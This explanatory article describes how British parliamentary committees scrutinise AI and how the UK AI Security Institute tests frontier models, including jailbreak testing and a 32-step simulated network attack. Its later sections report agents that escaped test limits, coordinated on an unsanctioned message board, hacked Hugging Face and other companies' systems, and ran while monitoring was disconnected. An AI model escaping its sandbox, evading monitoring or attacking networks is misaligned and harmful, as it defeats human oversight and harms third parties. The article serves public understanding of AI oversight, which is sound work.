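# Parliamentary inquiries into AI and the role of government AI safety institutes

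## What are parliamentary inquiries and AI safety institutes?

A parliamentary inquiry is an investigation by a committee of legislators into a stated question. The committee gathers evidence, questions ministers and other witnesses, and then normally publishes a report with recommendations for the government. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches their risks, usually without power to enforce rules. Governments began founding these institutes in 2023. Committees in the United Kingdom and Australia reported on AI in November 2026, and legislators in the United States, the European Union, Ireland and Canada have taken up related questions.

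### Legislature, ministry, institute, regulator

A legislature passes laws and holds ministers to account for what their departments do. The British House of Commons does much of this scrutiny through select committees, small groups of members of parliament (MPs) who examine a department or a subject. The principle that every department has a Commons committee to scrutinise it dates from 1979, according to the Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?* (2023). A joint committee draws its members from both the Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which reported on AI in September 2026, has up to 12 members, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Committees can ask questions and make recommendations, but they cannot pass laws by themselves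 and have no laboratory for examining AI models.

A ministry, usually called a department in Britain, sets policy and budgets. In October 2026, for example, British ministers announced an extra £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

An institute such as UK AISI supplies the technical knowledge. The minister Feryal Clark told an MP that its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (*AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Its scientists study questions such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Some of this work is pre-deployment testing, done before a developer releases a model, and the scientists depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. UK AISI has no statutory power,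 as the Joint Committee on Human Rights notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), so if a test goes badly, it can warn the developer and the government but cannot forbid the release.

A regulator has legal powers to require certain conduct and penalise breaches. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, but none covers AI alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). They include Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Both told the human rights committee that their powers over AI apply where someone deploys or uses it. Neither can refuse a new AI product or insist on approving it first. Ministers chose this arrangement deliberately. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether UK AISI would receive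 statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point of use.

The Commons business committee proposed a different division of labour in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the resulting requirements, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Britain has no regulator with the power to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model.

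### What a committee investigates, and what a frontier model is

A parliamentary committee opens an inquiry by publishing terms of reference, which state what it will examine. It then takes written and oral evidence and publishes a report, to which the government must formally respond. On 8 November 2023, for example, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was near the end of a long inquiry into the governance of AI. It questioned Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing an international summit held by the government the week before, and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, about the summit. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), covers questions 653 to 755 of the inquiry. MPs asked whether biased AI counted as unsafe, why China had stayed outside an agreement on testing, and whether a model might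 learn from the tests that governments ran on it. Clifford answered the last question by saying that the AI safety institute's agreements with companies kept its inputs out of future models, but that he could not go into great detail. The committee could question him further, but it had no model of its own on which to check his answer.

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is the trained software behind a product such as the chatbot ChatGPT, and "general-purpose" means that it can draft a letter, write a computer program or answer a question about chemistry. In 2023 the standard example was GPT-4, made by the American company OpenAI. By October 2026 UK AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as the AI minister confirmed in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Clifford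 told the MPs that one reason for testing is that neither governments nor developers can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do in a particular field, even though greater investment tends to produce greater capability. He said GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train, and he expected its successors in 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times as much investment.

### From Bletchley to Munich

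The summit that the committee was examining took place at Bletchley Park, north of London, in early November 2023. UK AISI was formed around the time of the summit, as the AI Safety Institute. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Clifford called it the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, which the parties had previously disagreed about. In a smaller session, nine leading developers agreed to work with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia so that governments could test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. China took no part in that session. Clifford told the MPs that this reflected jurisdiction more than disagreement, because Chinese and Western companies served separate markets.

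Developers already test their own products, but Clifford saw two limits to relying on this. He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in spending six months testing GPT-4, largely with its own staff. But private companies lack the state's knowledge of the gravest cyber and biological threats, so in his view they cannot test adequately for them. He also noted that OpenAI had faced little competition at the time, whereas a developer that now held back a finished model for months would lose customers. An institute inside government addresses the first problem fairly directly, since its staff can work with the security services. It does less about the second, because a government tester also needs time with the model before release, and the developer decides how much time to allow.

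In a report of 28 May 2024, the science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team of researchers but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Its scientists would study whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or mount cyber-attacks, and how it might undermine human control. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse. The scientists would not look into freedom of speech or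 decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". Kyle also assured developers that the institute's testing was not a barrier to market access.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias and free speech, and gave a funding scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, as an example. He also said that "security" covered more than hostile people and, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, warned that risks might come from the models themselves.

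It is less clear than the government suggested whether the institute's work changed along with its name. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), Kyle said that the work "won't change". In Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. The Bletchley agreement supports them, since it provided for tests of only the most extreme risks. But when the science committee's chair asked Clifford in 2023 whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, he said he thought it was, and the summit had held sessions on such harms. The government's idea of AI safety had therefore been wider than the testing programme, and in 2025 Kyle brought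 the name into line with the programme. This matters to Parliament because its committees are still interested in the wider range of harms. The human rights committee's report of September 2026 dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and the government's testers have instructions to leave at least discrimination to others.

### Similar bodies abroad

UK AISI was the first state-backed organisation of its kind, and countries across the world have created similar institutes "in UK AISI's image", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer by Baroness Lloyd (2026) to a member of the House of Lords. Lloyd is a minister describing her own government's institute, and the others resemble it less closely than her phrase implies. Singapore and Australia kept "safety" in the name. The United States founded its body as the US AI Safety Institute but has renamed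 it more than once, and the name Lloyd used in March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has "standards" in place of "safety".

The institutes also differ in their duties, resources and place in government. The Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI) is part of the federal industry department, and the American centre is part of the Commerce Department. The British institute now sits at the centre of government.

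The institutes cooperate through bilateral agreements and through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which UK AISI coordinates. On 25 May 2026, British and Australian ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra. Under it, the two institutes share information on what frontier models can do, work on good practice in testing, and may exchange staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). This cooperation may be valuable to a small or recent institute, though sharing findings is not the same as having access to the models.

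### Where the British institute sits now

UK AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up that department within days of taking office. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026), he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved with it. A new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser, joined the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and most digital matters went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

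The government no longer has a technology secretary. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the old department, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026). Burnham has since added a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street announced the committee in *We need to draw a line in the sand* after he gave evidence to MPs on 30 November 2026.

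The move has brought the institute closer to the prime minister. Heloise Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* (2026), a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, that it has also spread responsibility for technology more thinly. She says the old department could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital strategy, whereas the AI minister now divides his time between two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service.

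Such changes also unsettle the committees. The Commons must amend its standing orders, the rules it makes for itself, before a committee can take a new name or remit. The Hansard Society says that no deadline applies and that in practice the government decides whether and how to make the change. The Business and Trade Committee has become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the department of the same name. The science committee's position was less settled. In *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, Tevye Markson (2026) reported that Onwurah wrote to three departments on 3 August 2026 to ask about the reorganisation, and complained that ministers had not confirmed press reports of where the old department's teams had gone. A month later she was still signing letters as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, although the department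 of that name no longer existed.

### Who knows, and who must ask

One of those letters, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), went to Narayan on 4 September. In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah asked what the government made of the incident, whether developers had to report such events, and how confident ministers were that developers tested their models robustly before release. Her committee had to put these partly technical questions to a minister because it could not investigate the models itself.

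Burnham's appearance on 30 November followed a similar course. Giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other select committees, he read aloud from a letter that UK AISI had sent him over the weekend. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* (2026) reports that the institute, while stressing its uncertainty, believed AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. The chairs learned of this grave technical judgement from the head of the government they were there to question, on a day when he had his own reasons to announce it. Parliament must hold ministers to account for their handling of AI but cannot test the models, and the scientists who can test them work for those ministers.

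## How does a committee investigate AI?

British select committees use the same procedure for AI as for any other subject. It works fairly well for policy questions, where ministers and companies can explain what they want and why, but less well for questions about how a particular model behaves, because members often cannot check the answers.

### From a subject to a report

Select committees choose their own subjects, and ministers cannot veto them. A committee that scrutinises a department must keep to that department's work, but AI now affects most departments, so several committees can examine it at once. During 2025 and 2026 the Treasury Committee looked at AI in financial services, the Joint Committee on Human Rights at its effects on rights, and the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, at its effects on companies and their staff.

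A committee normally publishes its terms of reference together with a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. The Business and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 10 March 2026, according to the parliamentary record, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The title does not suggest an investigation of dangerous models, but terms of reference guide an inquiry without confining it, and this inquiry moved a long way from its starting point.

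Members use the written submissions to decide whom to question and in what order. The Joint Committee on Human Rights closed its call for written evidence in September 2025 and then began public hearings. It questioned three national regulators at the fifth hearing. At the last, on 25 February 2026, it questioned Microsoft and Meta, then the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Hearing the minister last lets members ask him about other witnesses' evidence. Parliamentary staff number the questions continuously through an inquiry and publish a transcript of each hearing, usually within days.

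Committees also gather information outside public hearings. Members of the business committee studied AI policy in India and visited Newcastle University, where staff told them that a household-name company had asked for AI without knowing how it would use it. Officials and companies may speak more freely in private briefings, but a committee that relies on what it hears there cannot show the public its evidence.

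The committee's staff then draft a report under the chair's direction. Members go through the draft in private and may propose amendments and vote on them. The formal minutes record any votes, and a member who disagrees with the whole report can have an alternative draft printed there, although Commons committees do not issue separate minority reports. Chairs generally seek unanimity, because ministers find it harder to dismiss a report that their own party's MPs have signed. A deadline can also force members to agree. The science committee approved its *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) on 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election, and published it on 28 May. If members had not finished before Parliament dissolved, the inquiry would have ended without a report.

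### The power to send for people and papers

The Commons gives its departmental committees their powers mainly through Standing Order No. 152. It lets them send for "persons, papers and records", appoint specialist advisers, travel, and meet when the House is not sitting. Committees nearly always start with an invitation and issue a formal order only if necessary. If someone defies an order, the committee can only report the matter to the whole House, which may find the person in contempt. The House has not fined anyone since 1666, and in practice its sanction is a public reprimand.

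A Commons committee cannot compel witnesses who are outside the UK, and most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), declined repeated invitations from the Commons culture committee. That November, when an American businessman whose company was suing Facebook visited London, the committee sent the Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the House's orders, to his hotel and obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. A committee could in principle order an AI developer's London staff to attend, but it cannot compel members of the House of Lords.

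Companies sometimes refuse to appear before a committee. Early in 2025 Google and OpenAI declined to attend a joint session of the science and culture committees on AI and copyright, saying that a government consultation was still open. According to Screen Daily's *Google and OpenAI urged to respond to UK government consultation on AI*, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, then sent both companies four written questions and asked them to attend any future session.

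New York's city council took a harder line in October 2026. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Their representatives and Meta's testified under oath, while Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Testifying under oath probably made it riskier for the companies to lie, but Menin still could not get any of the four that testified to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, either because they had no estimate or because they would not give one.

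A witness before a Commons committee has no general right to withhold an answer because it is commercially confidential, but members often accept a redacted document or hear the evidence in private. They may have good reason to do so with frontier models, because publishing details of a security flaw could help someone exploit it.

Convention limits committees' access to officials. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance on giving evidence, known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants speak for their ministers and under their direction. A committee may ask for a named official, and the minister should normally agree but makes the final decision. Parliament has never approved these rules, and committees dispute some of them. They still affect access to the UK AISI because its staff work inside a government department. Even a meeting can take time to arrange, as Byrne (2026) complained to the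 institute's director in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*.

### Where members find technical knowledge

Few MPs have worked with AI models, and committee staff tend to be generalists. A committee can appoint specialist advisers, usually academics or former practitioners, who suggest questions and help members judge the answers but have no vote. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) gives both Houses short, reviewed briefings on research, and the House of Commons Library answers members' enquiries. These advisers and offices can explain what a published test measured and where it may mislead, but they cannot repeat it on an unreleased model.

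Academic witnesses bring knowledge from outside the companies. The business committee's first panel, on 14 April 2026, included the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall. According to the UK Parliament transcript, a witness called the companies' hype and marketing "so misleading" and blamed commercial pressure, saying that none of the big developers was making a profit and only those with plenty of money could last. MPs could check the financial part of that claim against company accounts, but they could not use these remarks to work out which of the companies' technical claims were hype.

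Former employees have seen things inside AI companies that academics have not. In October, four of them told the business committee that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers and Law. Parliamentary privilege protects such witnesses from being sued in Britain over what they tell a committee, but it does not bind American courts. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly after they leave, and former colleagues may remember the same events differently. A committee can check their accounts by asking for documents or a second witness, though the documents generally belong to the employer.

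The UK AISI can also supply technical evidence, as far as ministers allow. Other experts move between government and AI developers. By September 2026, Matt Clifford, who explained the Bletchley summit to MPs in 2023, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. In her 4 September letter to Narayan, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information.

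### The ministers' session of 8 July

The business committee's inquiry spent its first months on the subject in its title. On 14 April the committee also heard a panel on investment, because British technology firms struggle to raise money as they grow. On 16 June its witnesses came from start-ups, small businesses and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, opened the 8 July hearing by calling it the inquiry's "final panel". The witnesses were three junior ministers: Narayan, Blair McDougall (small business) and Kate Dearden (employment rights).

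The committee's transcript contains 43 questions, numbered 195 to 237. Six of them, all from the MP Charlie Maynard, were about whether the government could protect the public from a dangerous model. The rest were mainly about growth, skills and jobs.

Maynard began by saying, correctly, that the UK AISI had no legal authority to make companies hand over models before release, but he wrongly inferred that it was "not testing any of these models". Narayan replied that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access voluntarily and that it had evaluated "all the core frontier models" they had recently produced. Members could check part of this. A minister in the House of Lords said that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their launch, and in September the Cabinet Office said the same of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks"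 as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But these statements also came from the government, and they cover only particular models. To verify "all", the committee would have needed a list of the models that Narayan counted as core. In January, an MP had asked which other developers had given the institute early access, and Narayan had replied in a written answer that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing.

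The next exchange was harder to resolve. Maynard said that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, done in a compressed period, had produced only interim results. Narayan denied that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, pointed to the safety documents that developers publish with them, and offered the committee more detail. Both may have been right, since testers can examine a model and still run out of time. MPs could read the published documents themselves, but the scientists who had done the testing were not on the panel to answer whether it had been sufficient.

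Maynard then quoted *AI Scenarios 2030*, a public government report, which warned that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan answered that this was one of several scenarios and had a "pretty low" probability. He did not give a figure or explain how officials had reached that estimate, and nobody asked him to.

Maynard put it to Narayan that Britain could not stop such models from being released, and Narayan agreed. This was his most useful answer and the easiest to verify, since Britain's lack of a legal power to stop them is a matter of public record. He added that Britain could not stop capable models spreading from China either, and should therefore prepare for the risks instead of trying to contain them. That argument is weaker than he made it sound, because a power over American developers might still reduce the danger even if it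 did not cover other sources.

Some questions went unanswered on the day. When the MP Justin Madders asked how many people worked in a government unit on AI and the future of work, Narayan offered to write with the latest number. A ministerial letter reached the committee at 3.55 pm, too late for members to study before they questioned the ministers.

### The July incidents and the September invitation

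Within days of that hearing, new incidents made the plan to finish outdated. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after communicating through an unsanctioned message board. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter from American legislators stating that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for roughly a week. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had entered the systems of three companies. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* adds that legislators wanted to know whether OpenAI's agents had evaded its safety controls, and that they cited reports that monitoring had been disconnected during some earlier tests.

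The incidents exposed a gap in the July questioning. Maynard and Narayan had mostly discussed whether officials could examine a model before its release. The harm at Hugging Face occurred during a developer's own testing, so an inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that people building the most advanced AI systems believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 22 September the business committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, inviting them to an urgent hearing. It asked them to confirm by 29 September whether they would come and to send written replies before the hearing. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* describes this invitation as MPs having "summoned" the companies.

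The letters contained ten questions, according to *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae. MPs asked for the companies' views on compulsory safety testing, the UK AISI's access to models and training data, and whether the executives who approve a release should be personally responsible for it. LBC reports that they also asked whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model or signs that people had lost control of it. Most of these questions were about what a company would accept, which its representative could answer with authority without having to prove that a particular model was safe.

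### The October hearing

All four companies sent policy executives on 13 October, and their answers about legislation differed. Infobae reports that Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said rules should be compulsory, and that Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some compulsory elements, beginning with incident reporting. When members asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind directly about a binding legal framework, he said his company's priority was work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing reliance on regulators for each sector. MPs can now compare these answers on the record with what the companies say when ministers publish a bill.

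Byrne told Wired that he had wanted to expose these differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A chair who sets out to prove a point may not look hard for evidence against it. Still, the disagreement was real, and although the companies had every opportunity to defend the voluntary system, only two came close to doing so.

MPs could not easily test the answers about safety. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", and offered this as proof that the company took safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. MPs could see that OpenAI had not released the model, but they had only his word for the reason and no way to tell whether the company had applied the same standard to the models it did release. Booth-Smith said of Anthropic's released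 models that "we think they are safe", which is the company's opinion. He also acknowledged that models could cause real harm if they helped people make biological or chemical weapons.

The witnesses said more about whether they could withdraw a dangerous model than their industry had before. In November 2023 a Lords committee asked Sherman and Larter, who then worked for Microsoft, whether their companies could recall an unsafe model. Sherman talked about responsible use by others and Larter did not reply, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*. In 2026 Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith told MPs that they would act on a warning from the intelligence services or the UK AISI. They said OpenAI could halt the training or release of a model that it controlled, and Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added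 that they did not always control models running on other companies' computers, according to *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The committee learned what each company promised and the limits of those promises, but could not test them without a real emergency.

The officials who followed gave plainer answers. Henry de Zoete, the director of the UK AISI, said that it did not certify, approve or reject models. Members asked Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, whether the whole regime was voluntary, and she confirmed that for the moment it was. Narayan had said the same in July, and nobody from the companies contradicted it. The committee's report followed in November.

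### Inquiry by letter

A committee can often get an answer sooner by writing than by holding a hearing, which takes weeks to arrange. On 25 June 2026 the Treasury Committee wrote about frontier models to three bodies concerned with the safety of the financial system: the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates financial firms) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC advises British organisations on defending their computers and is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It does not answer to the Treasury, so the committee was seeking expertise from outside the department it oversees.

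The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), replied on 9 July. He agreed that frontier AI posed cybersecurity risks and referred the committee to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report*, published that week. The committee published his letter five days later. The Treasury Committee's letter to the NCSC, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026), and the centre's reply of 16 July, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026), did not appear until 2 September, nearly seven weeks after the centre replied. By then, the July incidents had changed the debate.

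Writing to several bodies at once lets a committee compare their accounts of the same risk. Letters suit technical subjects because recipients can consult specialists and check facts before replying. But recipients can also word their replies to avoid an awkward point, and no MP is there to ask the question again. Maynard's exchange with Narayan about incomplete tests depended on an immediate follow-up, which would have taken weeks by letter.

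The Treasury Committee had used letters differently the year before, during its inquiry into AI in financial services. In September 2025 it asked six technology companies how they had prepared for system failures and what they thought of proposed legislation, according to City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services*. The Treasury Committee (2025) published the replies on 9 October. According to Financial Institutions News's summary, Anthropic described its product for banks, and Meta said that it had no specific strategy for the sector. Because the companies were describing themselves, the replies are better evidence of their stated positions than of how well they had prepared. The letters were part of a longer investigation, with hearings and a report in January 2026. UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025) shows that the formal responses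 were published in April, more than fourteen months after the inquiry opened.

Onwurah gave Narayan only two weeks, until 18 September, to answer her letter about Hugging Face. Among other things, she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering new statutory requirements. She could not make him reply by then, but she told him she intended to publish both her letter and his response.

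## What can an institute test if developers may refuse?

UK AISI can test a product already on sale without the developer's cooperation, because its staff can use the product as customers do. They can also examine any model whose files anyone may download. But a developer can withhold a model until its release, and can indefinitely withhold the internal versions and records that customers never see. A government needs access to these if it wants to act before the public is exposed to a risk.

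The institute has therefore relied on developers' goodwill, and received a good deal of it in its first two years. In October 2025 Narayan told an MP in a written answer that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that it worked with developers before and after release.

### How an evaluation works

Before an institute evaluates an unreleased model, it agrees with the developer on which version the testers will use, how long they will have access, and what the developer may do with the testers' questions. Clifford assured MPs that the institute's inputs stay out of future models. This matters because a developer that kept the questions would learn what officials feared and could train its next model to pass the tests.

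The testers then decide which of the dangers in the institute's remit to look for. Besides measuring what a model can do, they test its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, to see how hard a user must work to get past them. Specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

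Designing the tasks is harder than choosing the subjects. A good task has a result that testers can check and some human standard for comparison. The institute grades cyber-attack tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task, which may require ten years' experience, for the first time in 2025. Testers cannot measure biological risks as directly, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a real pathogen. They use substitutes, such as scientific questions and harmless laboratory work by untrained people, and must then judge how far success would carry over to making a weapon.

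A model may respond differently to the same instruction, so testers run each task repeatedly and report how often the model succeeds. They also fix a budget for each attempt, usually in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and a small budget can make a capable model look harmless.

The developer normally learns the results in private, while it can still fix a weakness, and it decides how to respond. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that on 6 October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on such work with UK AISI and the US centre. Publication comes last, and only some evaluations are published. The institute has good reason not to print a working jailbreak, but a reader who sees only the published evaluations cannot tell what the others found.

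### The 32-step attack

UK AISI's most instructive cyber test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from finding the computers on the network to taking control of all of it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model works alone, issuing commands and reading the results, while software records how far it gets. Separate puzzles can test a model on many useful techniques, but the simulation also tests whether it can combine them over a long period, for example by using a password found early on to open a machine it reaches much later.

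The institute's published results for 2026 show a rapid change. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, did not complete the attack. It averaged 9.8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps, so an attacker could have improved its performance considerably by paying for more computing. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

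Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. The difference between Mythos Preview's three successes and GPT-5.5's two is therefore almost no evidence of which is the better attacker. The rise from fewer than two steps to repeated complete takeovers is much stronger evidence of improvement, even allowing for the larger budgets.

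The average also combines two different kinds of attempt. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs stopped after an average of about 18 steps. These failures may matter less to a defender than they seem to. An attacker who had a 30% chance of success each time and could retry freely would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But this assumes the attempts are independent, and on a real network a failed attack may alert the operators.

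The simulation lacked active defenders and many ordinary security tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it access and told it to do so, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. A completed run also does not show whether a member of the public could get the finished product to cooperate, which depends on its safeguards. Opus 4.6 improved with a larger budget, which suggests that a failed run does not prove a model is safe.

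Ministers made quick use of the result. In City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, Narayan called Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" and noted that it was the first to complete the simulation. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* (April 2026) warned that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The letter's wording was looser than that of the December press release, which had applied the eight-month figure to the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided and had stressed that controlled tests were not an assessment of real-world risk. Businesses had good reason to strengthen their defences in April, but the test could not measure how likely an attack was.

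### What a developer can provide

An institute's "access" to a model can range from a customer's account to a desk in the developer's office. In his evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023, Clifford proposed that, at a minimum, governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will receive it. For a chatbot, that means testing through the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers should be able to do the same. If the developer plans to publish the model's files, testers need the complete model, because nobody can recall the copies.

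Clifford thought that in many cases the companies themselves would say this minimum did not go far enough. The table lists five kinds of access and their limits.

| What the developer provides | What testers can find out | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What customers can get the product to do | Abilities hidden by filters; any danger that needed attention before release |
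| Pre-release model | Dangerous abilities, while the developer can still delay or change the model | The effect of later changes to the model or its safeguards |
| Model with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the finished product would resist misuse |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained and tested the model, and what went wrong | Anything that staff did not record or hand over |
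| Staff inside the company | How the company uses its models and decides to release them | Work that managers keep from them |

Testers learn most by testing a model both with and without its safeguards. When a chatbot refuses to help with a cyber-attack, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or is declining to use it. They can measure the skill with a second version that does not refuse, then return to the first to see how well the safeguards contain it. This comparison matters if criminals might steal the model or find a jailbreak.

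Providing such a version is riskier for a developer than providing an early account on its chatbot, since a leak could do real damage. Some developers have still gone well beyond the minimum. According to Whittaker, UK AISI's own description of its work in September 2025 mentioned "deep system access" provided by developers.

Documents and resident staff would help with accidents during a developer's own testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Test records might reveal an earlier near miss, and a government scientist working in the company might hear about one at the time. But the scientist may hesitate to report colleagues they depend on for information, and without a legal right to be there, they would stay only as long as the company wished.

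### The Bletchley promise and the call for names

The developers at Bletchley agreed, in Clifford's words, to "work with Governments", and Britain was only one of several. They did not promise to give Britain every new model, so a developer that showed its model only to American officials could argue, with some justification, that it had kept its word.

On 13 December 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had tested existing models and demonstrated some results at the summit, but had not tested the next generation "because they are not ready to be evaluated yet". Ministers were therefore presenting the agreement as an achievement before any developer had needed to honour it.

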